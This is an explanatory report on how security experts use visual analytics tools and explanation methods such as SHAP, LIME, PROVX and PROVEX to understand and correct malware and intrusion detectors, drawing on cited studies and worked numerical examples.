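# Expert correction of security classifiers through visual tools, and the safety of editing model weights by hand

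## What is a security classifier, and why would an expert need to correct it?

A security classifier, or detector, is a computer model that scores how likely a file, an email or a network connection is to be malicious. Detectors run inside antivirus programs, spam filters and the systems that monitor a company's network. Older products relied on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from malware (malicious software) that analysts had already found, so a slightly altered copy could go undetected. A training program instead adjusts a detector on thousands or millions of examples labelled "malicious" or "harmless" until its scores match the labels well. Commercial products use both approaches in sequence. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual order in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. Blocklists and signatures settle the easy files first,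 then models inspect files without running them, and the last stage monitors what a program does while it runs on a user's machine.

Detectors still make mistakes, and the people who encounter them are often security specialists who did not build the model. Visual analytics, in which a person works with data and a model through interactive displays, can show these specialists how the detector reached a verdict and sometimes let them change the detector. How much a change helps depends on how the detector is built and why it went wrong.

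### From features to a score

Most detectors work on features, a list of numbers that software computes from a file, network connection or email. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of more than 3.2 million files for testing detectors, describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers. These cover the file's size, its entropy (how random the bytes look, which is high for compressed or encrypted data), the presence of 76 telling pieces of text, the header fields, and details of the digital signature, such as whether the signer issued their own certificate. For a network connection, the features might be its duration, ports and number of bytes sent; for an email, they might be the words, links and sender's address.

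A classifier's features can also exclude the file's contents. *Measuring and Detecting Malware Downloads in Live Network Traffic*, by Vadrevu, Rahbarinia and colleagues, describes AMICO, a malware download detector that they ran on a university network from July 2012 to March 2013. Its features record where a file came from, including how many machines on the network had already downloaded it, how many earlier downloads from the same domain or server had turned out to be malicious, and whether the web address ends in ".gif" although the file is a program. The reasoning is that malware authors alter each copy to escape signatures and keep changing domains to escape blocklists, so a malicious file tends to be rare and to come from a new address.

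The model then combines the features into one score. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a feature, each w is its weight (a number set in training that determines how much the feature counts), and b is a starting value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −2, a missing signature adds 1.5, high entropy adds 1, and a history of downloads by many other machines subtracts 3. An unsigned, high-entropy file that nobody has downloaded before scores 0.5. The same file with that download history scores −2.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts these scores to values between 0 and 1, about 0.62 and 0.08. This is called a glass-box model because anyone can see how much each feature contributed to the score.

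A random forest is harder to read. It consists of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests (is the file signed? if not, has this domain served malware before?) that ends in a verdict. The training program grows each tree from a different random sample of the examples, and the share of trees that vote "malicious" can serve as the score. AMICO is a random forest. Joyce and colleagues' own detector uses boosted trees, a closely related method in which each new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. A single small tree is easy to follow, but a model made of a hundred trees has no single number for how much a missing signature counts.

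In a neural network, the features pass through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last unit gives the score. A weight in an early layer therefore affects the score only through the layers after it. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) classify weighted sums and decision trees as white-box models (called glass-box here) and random forests and neural networks as black boxes. They warn that a developer who replaces the feature names with integers turns even a readable model into a black box.

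Black-box classifiers are sometimes no more accurate than interpretable ones. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* that decision trees did as well as deep neural networks on the two sets of network attacks they tested.

### The threshold, and what it does to the alerts

The detector turns scores into decisions by using a threshold and treating any item that scores above it as malicious. It can wrongly flag a harmless item (a false positive) or let a malicious one through (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. On downloads that arrived after its training period, AMICO caught 95.8% of malicious files with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones, and 78.3% with a stricter threshold that flagged 0.1%.

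Some systems use two thresholds and leave a grey zone between them. *The goods, the bads and the uglies* (Angelini, Aniello and colleagues, 2017) presents a visual tool, built on top of AMICO, for the downloads in this zone, the "uglies" of the title. A security manager can inspect how the system classified one of these downloads and reclassify it as good.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a detector checks enough items. Suppose a network has a million downloads a day, 100 of them malicious, and the detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would catch 99 malicious downloads and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

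| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (999,900) | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The share of alerts that are real is 99 / (99 + 1,000), or about 9%. Raising that share to half would require cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% without losing any detections. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls the failure to do this calculation the base-rate fallacy. In its survey covering 30 leading security papers, 77% of the authors who answered agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in the field.

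Plain accuracy does not reveal the problem. The detector in the example classifies about 99.9% of downloads correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly. Subasi and colleagues therefore recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the table and runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right). The detector in the example scores about 0.30.

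The result also depends heavily on the network. On an average day, AMICO's university had 24 confirmed malicious downloads, 253 harmless ones, and 67 on which antivirus products disagreed. Excluding those 67, the looser threshold would give about 23 real alerts a day and two or three false ones. Its false-positive rate is ten times that of the detector in the example, but malware was far more common among the downloads it classified.

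The analyst on duty in the million-download network gets about 1,100 alerts a day, and ten out of eleven are wrong. A malicious file that the classifier misses raises no alert, so the errors an expert sees and can correct are overwhelmingly false positives.

### Why a trained detector goes wrong in use

This arithmetic holds only if the detector performs in use as it did in testing, and often it doesn't. One reason is the spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese app markets. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from. When the team took both kinds of app from Google's store, the share of malware it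 caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, looked for such features in malware detectors for Windows programs. They suspected packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents. Malware authors use it to hide their code, but ordinary software firms also use it for protection and smaller files. Mohammed and Zhang trained a neural network on sets of 8,792 programs. Half the programs were malicious, and all of those were packed. The share of harmless programs that were packed varied between sets, from none to all. They then fitted a small decision tree to imitate the network, ranked the features the tree used, and inspected the actual bytes with security experts.

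When the training set had no packed harmless programs, the top feature in four runs out of five was the text "QQSV". These letters are four routine machine instructions read as text, and they are a trace of the compiler, the tool that built the program. Packing had scrambled this trace in most of the malware. Once the set included packed harmless programs, the model relied on fragments of digital certificates instead, even when every program was packed. Mohammed and Zhang counted at least 85% of the important features as unrelated to malicious behaviour. Boosted trees trained on the same data showed much the same pattern.

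The ranking describes the imitation tree, which may differ from the network. And a missing certificate is real, though weak, evidence. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, so someone who knows the field has to decide which it is.

Attacks also change in response to detectors. *Trident* (2026) describes malware developers who upload early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which checks each file with about 70 antivirus products, and then rework the code until nothing flags it. The general problem, called concept drift, is that the items a detector receives stop resembling the ones it was trained on. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes it mainly to new functions, disguised code and adaptation to new environments.

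The passage of time alone seems to harm a detector less than one might expect. Joyce and colleagues tested theirs on files up to twelve weeks newer than its training data, and it scored 0.997 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 on malware families absent from the training data, and 0.57 on some 6,300 evasive malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had at first missed. Part of these drops is an artefact, because the measure falls when malicious files are scarcer in the test. But the new-family test had fewer malicious files than the evasive one and the detector still scored much higher on it, so the evasive files really are harder to detect.

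The standard remedy for drift already depends on experts. They label a batch of new samples, and the designers add these to the training data and retrain the model. *Trident* calls this effective but costly and slow, because expert time is expensive.

Classifiers can also make mistakes because their training data lacked local habits. Kaya and colleagues studied detectors that judge a program by its actions. Developers usually train these in a sandbox, a sealed test machine, where they catch about 95% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. On records from real users' computers in 2018, detectors trained in the sandbox caught about 17%. Part of that drop occurred because the real-world records contained only programs that the earlier stages of an antivirus product had failed to classify. Adjusting the sandbox test to a similarly hard mix lowered the 95% to about 60%, so the change of surroundings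 accounts for a little over half of the drop. Even moving from one commercial sandbox to another lowered the best detector's rate from 95% to 70%. Detectors trained on data from users' own machines did much better on the real-world records, but still caught only 49%.

Kaya and colleagues also found that the detectors relied on a spurious feature. Much malware checks for a sandbox and quits early if it finds one, so the detectors learned to treat very short records as a sign of malware, a rule that fails on real machines.

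### Where a correction can land

Imagine a payroll program that a firm wrote for five of its own accountants. It has no signature, almost nobody downloads it, and it sits on a server that the detector has no history for. By AMICO's features it looks a good deal like malware. The firm's security analyst knows that it is harmless, and she can put that knowledge in four different places:

- the verdict: she releases this one file, and the model stays as it was;
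- the label: she marks the file as harmless in the training data, where it counts the next time the model is trained;
- the feature: she removes or redefines a property that the score depends on, such as the download count;
- the weight: she changes a number inside the model by hand, so that a missing signature, say, counts for less from now on, in every file.

These corrections are listed roughly from the narrowest effect to the widest. Releasing the payroll program affects one file, whereas lowering the weight for missing signatures also lowers the score of every unsigned piece of malware. Correcting labels seems like a safe middle option, and labels do need correcting, because human analysts didn't assign most of them. Joyce and colleagues, for example, label a file malicious when at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it.

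### The expert and the model designer

In this report, an expert is a specialist who uses the model but did not build it, like the analyst in the payroll case. Nadeem and colleagues call this person the model user, a broad category that includes analysts, operators and other practitioners. They distinguish model users from model designers, who build, train and check the model, and from adversaries, who want it to fail. An expert asks why the detector flagged a particular file and what to do about it, while a designer needs to know whether the model as a whole works as intended. The two often work in different departments or companies, and Nadeem and colleagues argue that they need different explanations.

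Six of the 75 studies in the survey combine the roles of model user and model designer, including Angelini and colleagues' download tool. Its explanations are meant to raise the analyst's confidence in the system, which serves a user, or, if they make no sense, to prompt an improvement to the model, which is design work. The roles are hard to separate even in the survey's own examples. Both are malware analysts, the user asking why a file was classified as malicious and the designer investigating misclassifications.

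A correction tool blurs the roles further, because it lets a user change the classifier as a designer would. The analyst knows about the payroll program, which the designer has never heard of. She may well also recognise "QQSV" as a compiler's trace, which the designer might never have noticed. But she normally lacks the designer's test data, so she can't find out how her change affects the other 999,999 downloads that day.

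## What do the visual tools show, and what do they let experts change?

The payroll program would probably fall into AMICO's grey zone, for which Angelini and colleagues built their tool. Their tool lets the analyst overrule the detector's decision about a single file. A few other tools let her judgement affect the model itself.

### Overruling the detector on one download

AMICO reassembles each downloaded file from the network traffic and adds it to the download history that its scores depend on. Perdisci (2017), one of AMICO's authors, notes that malware campaigns change the server's IP address less often than the domain or the file's content, while all three stay fairly stable for ordinary programs.

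The display shows the geographical locations of the downloaded files. The analyst can also inspect the random forest behind a verdict and follow the paths through its trees. In an invented example, one tree might vote "malicious" on the payroll program because the domain has no track record, only one machine has fetched the file before, and the server's address is new. The analyst knows why each of these facts is true and why none of them matters here, so she changes the download's label from uncertain to good.

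Her change affects only that verdict and doesn't alter the forest. She couldn't simply turn down the importance of "few earlier downloads", because many tests across many trees use it, each with its own cut-off.

Even changing the verdict on one file can affect the scores of later files, depending on where the tool stores the new verdict. AMICO's score depends partly on a server's past record. If that record counted the payroll program as malicious and the analyst's change corrects the entry, the next file from that server gets a better score without any retraining. The analyst wants this effect as long as no attacker takes over the server.

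Nadeem and colleagues doubt that browsing the forest helps. Each file has about 100 paths, one for each tree, and Nadeem and colleagues argue that exploring them all at once makes it no easier to decipher what the model is doing. The problem is probably worse for files in the grey zone. The trees presumably disagree about these files, so an analyst who reads the paths will find dozens of reasons to release a file and dozens to block it.

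Nadeem and colleagues would rather give users less explanation when their trust is high and more when it is low. This saves time, but an analyst who trusts a bad detector gets the least help noticing its flaws. Their concern about time is still fair, because they cite a much simpler tool, which only plots errors and lists the top anomalies, that could take analysts a full day to get used to.

### Showing less of the model

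Sopan and colleagues' 2018 dashboard shows far less. It is for a security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's alerts. According to Nadeem and colleagues, it explains each alert with one approximated decision path and a list of the important features, and the analysts found the path generally helpful. The dashboard is meant to help them dismiss false alarms quickly, so they again correct the verdict on an alert.

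An approximated path is readable because it leaves out some of what the model does. An analyst who objects to a step in the path can't be sure that the step was part of the model's decision. That uncertainty matters a lot if she wants the designers to remove a feature, but little if she only wants to close the alert.

Outside security, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2021) addressed the same difficulty for finance, social care and health care. Their tool, VisRuler, helps users extract individual decisions from random forests and boosted trees by visual inspection. A malware analyst could read and dispute a few extracted rules one at a time, which she can't do with a hundred trees. But crossing out a rule would not change the trees it came from, so someone would still have to rebuild or retrain the model.

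DeepAID, a 2021 tool that Nadeem and colleagues also review, explains neural networks that look for unusual network activity. It builds a readable stand-in for the neural network called an automaton, a diagram of states and the moves between them. Users can study the automaton to understand and, if necessary, improve the neural network.

Other tools reduce the number of items an analyst has to look at. A 2022 system by Van Ede and colleagues, covered in the same survey, groups related alerts so that analysts examine only the outliers and a sample from each group. This drastically reduces the workload, but one judgement may have to cover a whole group of alerts, so a single mistake may affect them all.

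### Who gets to change the model

In *A visual analytics loop for supporting model development*, Chen, Walton and Maguire (2015) proposed that people keep developing a security model while it is in use, because every model is sensitive to conditions that differ from those it was developed in. Their prototype looks for insider threats in companies, such as employees who misuse their access. It has three types of operator (monitors, analysts and modelers) and different visualizations for different stages of the work.

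With this division of labour, a monitor might notice the repeated alert about the payroll program, an analyst might establish that the program is harmless, and a modeler might decide whether the model should change. The analyst's knowledge then reaches someone who can test the change on other files. However, this process takes longer, and the modeler has to rely on a colleague's report to understand what the analyst saw.

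Few visual tools serve several kinds of user. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025) reviewed 90 systems in which people and software both take the initiative, and only two of them served several kinds of stakeholder. The review covers visual analytics in general, not just security.

An expert can also store her knowledge outside the model. Wagner et al. (2015), in *Visualization Systems for Malware Analysis*, argue that malware analysis cannot be fully automated because experts have to identify, correct and disambiguate intermediate results. *A Bigram Supported Generic Knowledge-Assisted Malware Analysis System* describes a tool that analysts use to explore long records of what a malware sample did when it ran. The tool draws on stored expert knowledge, which speeds up their search and is meant to improve its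 outcome. A wrong entry in such a store could mislead the next analyst, even if no detector used it.

### When the software suggests and the analyst checks

With the tools described so far, the analyst has to find the mistake herself. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents PROVX, a system that looks for the cause of a mistake and prompts an analyst to confirm it. (PROVEX is a different system.) PROVX produces a short list of suspicious interactions, so there is much less on the screen than in Angelini and colleagues' tool.

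The system works on provenance graphs, which record what happened on a computer. The nodes are programs, files and network connections, and each edge records one acting on another, such as a browser starting a program. A graph neural network, which combines information about each node and its neighbours, scores regions of the graph. The size of the alerts is a problem. Wu and colleagues put the average alert for several earlier detectors at between 62,125 and 95,000 items to review.

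PROVX searches for the few edges whose removal would change the verdict. In one attack from the test data, a browser extension called pass_mgr starts a program called gtcache, which contacts the attacker's server and searches the machine for sensitive information. Removing some of the edges between pass_mgr and the command shell does not change the detector's verdict, but removing one of them along with the edge that represents pass_mgr starting gtcache changes it to harmless.

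Trying every combination is hopeless, since a region with just 100 edges has more than 10³⁰ possible sets to remove. PROVX instead gives each edge a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and adjusts all the numbers gradually to make this quantity as small as possible:

α × (probability of the original verdict) + (1 − α) × (distance from the original graph)

The left-hand term falls as the detector becomes less confident in its prediction, and the right-hand term rises as PROVX removes more of the graph. α sets the balance between them. Later in the search, an added penalty holds in place the numbers that are already close to 0 or 1. The detector's weights stay fixed. At the end, PROVX ranks the edges by how close they are to removal, and the analyst chooses how many to see.

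Wu and colleagues tested this on two public collections of staged attacks. With one of their three detectors, each list for the OpTC collection had ten edges. About 90% of these lists contained at least one real attack step, but only 13% of the listed edges were real steps. On the other collection, each list had 30 edges, and between 94% and 98% of the listed edges were real steps, though they covered only about 30% of the attack. Removing the listed edges and blanking out the information about the nodes they joined reversed the verdict in 46% of alerts on average across all detectors and collections.

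Wu and colleagues explain the low figure for OpTC by noting that an edge may be crucial to the alert without being one of the steps that experts marked as part of the attack. PROVX finds what the detector depends on, which may be a spurious feature, so an analyst correcting the model still has to judge the list.

The correction itself uses the same search in reverse, for attacks that the detector missed:

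1. The researchers take a known attack and add harmless-looking activity to its graph. They keep the disguised versions that the detector lets through.
2. PROVX searches for the smallest part of the graph whose removal brings the "malicious" verdict back. This part is the suspected camouflage.
3. An analyst checks the suggestion and rejects it if the part is merely ambiguous or the evidence is weak.
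4. The designers retrain the detector on two graphs, both labelled malicious: the full disguised attack, and what remains of it without the camouflage.

Training on the full graph teaches the detector to recognize a disguised attack, while training on the remainder keeps it focused on the underlying attack. The analyst checks the examples to keep unreliable ones out of the training data, where they could increase false positives. She approves or rejects examples but doesn't edit the weights herself, which change only when the detector is retrained.

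On the disguised samples, the detector's recall (the share of attacks it caught) improved by 22.2% after retraining, and its precision (the share of its alerts that were real) improved by 43.7%. Wu and colleagues call this a preliminary test. The study had no human subjects, so the gains don't show whether analysts can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Wu and colleagues also don't report how retraining affected the detector's performance on ordinary activity. They warn that analysts may concentrate on the short list and overlook real threats outside it.

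PROVX is the clearest case in security of an expert accepting or rejecting a machine's suggestion about why a detector failed. In simpler systems, people judge a single reading or email rather than the cause of an error. Nadeem and colleagues describe one such system for medical devices that monitor patients at home. It holds back any reading that looks like the result of an attack and asks medical staff to validate it. Microsoft's triage agent for reported phishing emails gives a verdict that analysts can dispute in ordinary language.

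Software can request a person's judgement without learning from it. In the systems Stähle and colleagues reviewed, the software agents had little autonomy and adapted themselves only sporadically.

### What people adjust when a tool lets them

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveys 184 papers from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference. In 60.3% of the papers, users took concrete action through the tool. In another 12.5%, they acted outside it, for example by writing code. The remaining 27.2% reported no action or only an imagined one, so they explain a model without showing anyone use the explanation to change it.

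Among 118 workflows for developing a model, these were the most common actions. The examples on the right are illustrations.

| What people adjust | Workflows | What this could mean for a malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 39 | Growing 200 trees instead of 100 |
| Features | 28 | Dropping the count of earlier downloads |
| Choice of samples | 25 | Training only on last year's files |
| Data | 20 | Deleting corrupted records |

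"Settings" here means hyperparameters, a designer's choices about how training will run. A change to any of the four normally takes effect through a new round of training, which suits designers, the main users of these tools for most of the decade. Experts have become common among the intended users only since about 2021, so the table probably describes designers' habits better than analysts'.

Fewer tools deal with labels, although labels are the natural place for much of an analyst's knowledge. Xing and colleagues found 36 systems that let people assign or correct labels, and 22 displayed neither the existing label nor the model's prediction directly. Many showed the overall distribution of correct and incorrect predictions instead. That can reveal a group of errors, but someone correcting one file would presumably want to know what the model predicted for it.

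Only about 15 papers described tools that could save, restore or manage earlier runs or versions of a model. This is a serious gap for correction tools, because an analyst who later discovers that a change let malware through needs to be able to restore the earlier model.

Xing and colleagues sorted users' actions into eleven named types, from redefining the task to editing a prompt, and none of them is changing a trained weight. They don't count the tools that allow it. A broader category could include such tools, since their list of interactions groups "model parameters" with hyperparameters. The list also includes changing the weights of sub-models in an ensemble, but these weights set how much each complete model counts towards the combined result, so changing them is much coarser than editing a number inside one model.

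The survey suggests that editing weights by hand is rare, though it doesn't show that nobody does it. The researchers revised their categories as they read, so they would probably have added one for hand editing if it were common. The survey's counts are a poor guide to how often security tools offer any of these actions, because it left out papers that apply machine learning and visual analytics to problems in a particular field. The tools by Angelini and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also appeared at a separate symposium on security visualization. Direct editing does exist elsewhere. GAM Changer, which doctors have tried on medical models, lets an expert adjust by hand how features contribute to a glass-box model's score.

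## Do the displays give experts good grounds for a correction?

An expert needs a reason to think a detector went wrong before she changes it. Most tools try to give her one by showing why the detector flagged an item. There are good arguments for this. Experts can object to a spurious feature only if they know the detector uses it. Nobody would have complained about "QQSV" if it hadn't appeared at the top of a ranking. Analysts also have to justify their decisions to other people. Nadeem and colleagues point out that courts don't accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can explain how it bears on the case.

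Explanations might also help analysts decide when to distrust the detector. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, warns that an opaque system can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Explanations should therefore aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of security assistants, recommends designing for this. It found that the style of explanation affected how well users' trust matched the assistant's reliability, how accurate their decisions were and how hard they had to work.

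An explanation justifies a correction only if it accurately reflects how the model works, the expert understands it, and it shows her what to change. An explanation can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, and most studies test only one.

### How SHAP and LIME explain a verdict

SHAP and LIME are among the most widely used explanation methods in security. Both list features with a number for how much each one contributed to the score. Neither needs access to the model's internals, because they work by feeding in altered inputs and recording how the score changes.

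SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector uses only two features, a missing signature and a low download count. It gives the average file a score of 0.1 and the payroll program 0.9. SHAP fixes some features at the payroll program's values, fills in the others from ordinary files, and averages the scores:

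| Features fixed at the payroll program's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Missing signature only | 0.2 |
| Low download count only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Fixing the signature before the download count raises the score by 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2. Fixing it after the download count raises the score by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. SHAP averages the two increases, so the missing signature gets 0.35. The download count gets 0.45, the average of 0.2 and 0.7. These contributions and the starting score of 0.1 add up to the final score of 0.9.

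With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order of fixing their values. Twenty features already have more than a million combinations, so practical versions need shortcuts, as Subasi and colleagues note.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works differently:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the file's features.
2. It runs the detector on each copy and records the score.
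3. It fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original.
4. It reports the weights of that sum.

These weights belong to LIME's own small model, so an expert can't edit them in the detector. LIME also relies on the detector behaving roughly like a weighted sum near the file being explained, and a model built from yes-or-no cut-offs may not behave that way.

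SHAP's numbers add up to the score, but they leave out most of how the model works. In the example, a missing signature matters a great deal when the file is also rare but hardly matters by itself, and the value of 0.35 doesn't show this difference. Someone who read 0.35 as a fixed penalty for unsigned files would be wrong about most of them.

There is also more than one sensible definition of importance. Subasi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model for predicting attacks:

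score = 0.9 × (1 if T is above 7, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × H

T is the density of network traffic, from 0 to 10, and H is the share of the last ten weeks with an attack. T seems more important because it has by far the larger coefficient, but H is more important if importance means how much a small change in the feature moves the score, because small changes in T have no effect except right at 7. An explanation can't be checked against the model until someone decides which definition of importance it should meet.

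### Is the explanation true to the model?

Nadeem and colleagues did a case study on CTU-13, a public collection of about 66 million network connection records, some from machines that researchers had infected with real malware. They trained a boosted-tree model on it that reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of malicious connections caught and the share of harmless ones let through, so guessing scores 50%. They then generated explanations for 140 connections, including 20 false positives and 20 false negatives.

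SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on a connection's start time and source port (the sender's port number). The start time counts seconds from a fixed date, so every new connection has a value that the model never saw in training. When Nadeem and colleagues moved one harmless connection four weeks into the past, the model's prediction changed from malicious, with 65% confidence, to harmless, with 94% confidence. The operating system normally chooses the source port arbitrarily, but the machines in this collection used only a few port numbers, so the source port revealed which machines were infected.

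This is a success for transparency. SHAP highlighted two spurious features, and a simple experiment confirmed that the start time was one. Ordinary feature selection would probably have kept both, because they predict the label so well within the collection. Retraining without them lowered balanced accuracy to 74.4%. Nadeem and colleagues call that an improvement because, they argue, the earlier figure would not have held up elsewhere. They are probably right, although they argue from what the features mean rather than from a test on another network.

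The explanations of single verdicts were less dependable. For one false positive, SHAP ranked the connection's state code (a record of how the connection opened and closed) first and the number of bytes from the sender second. LIME ranked the state code seventh and the sender's bytes last, with a weight that rounded to zero. Its top feature was the source port, which SHAP ranked fifth. Across all 140 connections, the two methods disagreed on the top three features at a rate of 25.5%. An analyst who saw only one of these lists could not tell that the other ranked the features differently.

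*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports much better agreement, with SHAP and LIME picking the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk decisions on Amazon's cloud service. But the paper also states that its SHAP tool doesn't work on the model LIME was explaining, so it is unclear what the figure compares.

Subasi and colleagues trained linear models, decision trees and small neural networks on two collections of attack traffic, then ranked the features by their importance to each model as a whole. They used SHAP, the simpler models' built-in measures, and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and records how much worse the model gets. The rankings were fairly steady on the 5G collection. For decision trees, all three methods put the same two features at the top, whatever random seed (the number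 that fixes the random choices in training) the researchers used. On the other collection, where more than 99% of the traffic was attacks, the top three features changed with the method and the seed.

The rankings for neural networks on this second collection also changed with the training settings, such as whether the network processed 256 or 512 examples at a time, even though performance changed by at most 0.1% on the standard measures and 2% on the Matthews correlation coefficient. Part of the problem is that 30 of the collection's 77 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. If two features carry the same information, shuffling one barely lowers performance because the model still has the other, so both can look unimportant.

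In a further test, Subasi and colleagues took the top three features from one model and trained a new decision tree on only those. Only one of five such sets passed their threshold on the 5G data (a Matthews correlation of 0.95), and four of eleven did on the other collection. Anyone who has built such a model would naturally give this result little weight, because a detector with 91 features may well need more than three of them.

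Subasi and colleagues conclude that such rankings have no tangible practical value for security experts, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Most of their comparisons involve retrained models, and two equally accurate models can rely on different features, so two different rankings can each be correct for its own model. The instability still matters for corrections, because an expert may persuade the designers to drop a feature and the next version of the detector may then rely on its near-duplicate.

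Explanations can also shift when the model stays the same. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) found that standard explanation methods sometimes picked different events after a slight change in the starting point of their search, especially when the logs contained several routes to the same conclusion. Their system, PROVEX, explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that tries to predict each event on a computer and treats badly predicted events as suspicious. For each 15-minute window of an alert, PROVEX takes the 25 worst-predicted events and searches for the connections between programs, files and network addresses that keep the suspicion score high. It then examines up to 20 suspicious programs or files more closely. One of its methods averages over many possible explanations to avoid settling on one arbitrarily.

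Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on one staged attack, in which a web server started a command shell. Removing the connections that PROVEX listed lowered the detector's probability by 0.82, while keeping only those connections lowered it by 0.15. Deleting the top-ranked connection, between the web server and the shell, cut the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert, whereas deleting a low-ranked one cut the score by 1% and left the alert in place. This is good evidence that the explanations reflect what the model relies on, though it comes from a single attack and includes no figures for stability.

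PROVEX tracked the model just as closely when the model was wrong. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless activity, such as a maintenance program behaving unusually. PROVEX listed the slightly unusual events behind the alert, which made the false alarm look justified. Dhanuka and Rastogi suggest that an analyst could spot the mistake from such a list, but they ran no formal user study and have not yet built the analysts' dashboard.

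### Does the expert understand it?

Researchers seldom check whether the displays give experts good grounds for a correction. Only 14% of the work that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed included a user study, with a median of eight participants. Because analysts' time is expensive, tool builders often walk through a few examples themselves. Nadeem and colleagues warn that the builders may choose examples where the explanation works.

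Their CTU-13 case, a walk-through for designers, contains an example of what users might get wrong. LIME gave almost every feature a very low weight for almost every connection. According to Nadeem and colleagues, the low weights mean that LIME's estimate is uncertain around that connection, but the list of weights doesn't show this. An analyst would naturally conclude that none of the features mattered much and that similar connections would get the same verdict.

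Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, measured how much this kind of background knowledge matters. They tested 44 university students on charts of wine data made with PCA and t-SNE, two methods that reduce many measurements to two so that each item can be plotted as a dot. At least one security dashboard also uses t-SNE. The students answered 97% of the basic chart-reading questions correctly, but only about 57% of those that required drawing a conclusion from the chart. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

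Students who knew more about a method tended to draw better conclusions from its charts, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. One possible mistake in the test was misreading distance. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together, but a large gap between two dots is a poor guide to how different the items are. A malware analyst could make the same mistake and clear a file because its dot lies far from the known malware. The study had only five knowledge questions per method, and it can't show that teaching people about the model would help, since stronger students may do better at everything. Still, experts who did not build the model are the most likely to lack this knowledge.

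Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tried showing people less. ContextBuddy is an assistant that selects the groups of features most relevant to a network alert. It learned what to select by imitating simulated analysts, because records of real analysts' choices are scarce. Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, each classified four alerts under each of three conditions:

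| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | A selection they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Correct on the model's false positives | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Correct on the model's false negatives | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust in the explanations (average rating) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants apparently had SHAP explanations in all three conditions, so the study compares longer explanations with shorter ones and can't show whether having an explanation is better than having none. Shorter explanations made people faster and more accurate but not more trusting. The false-positive results matter most here because analysts mostly see errors of that kind. When the screen showed every feature, none of the 13 participants recognised the false alarm.

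However, each of those percentages is based on only 13 answers, and the condition with the adjustable selection always came last, when people may have been tired. Participants said afterwards that it felt like having two versions of the assistant. They wavered when the two gave different evidence, though experienced analysts might cope better.

Another drawback of ContextBuddy for correcting the detector is that it computes its explanations from separate classifiers, each trained on a particular combination of feature groups. The explanation for a selection of groups therefore describes a model that never used the other features. If the deployed detector relied on a spurious feature outside the selection, the analyst wouldn't see that.

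*TraceRAG* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search an Android app's code for malicious behaviour and write a report that points to the code responsible. An analyst can check the report against the code, which she can't do with a SHAP value. In a test of the system, members of Google's Android security team submitted 31 reviews covering 24 apps.

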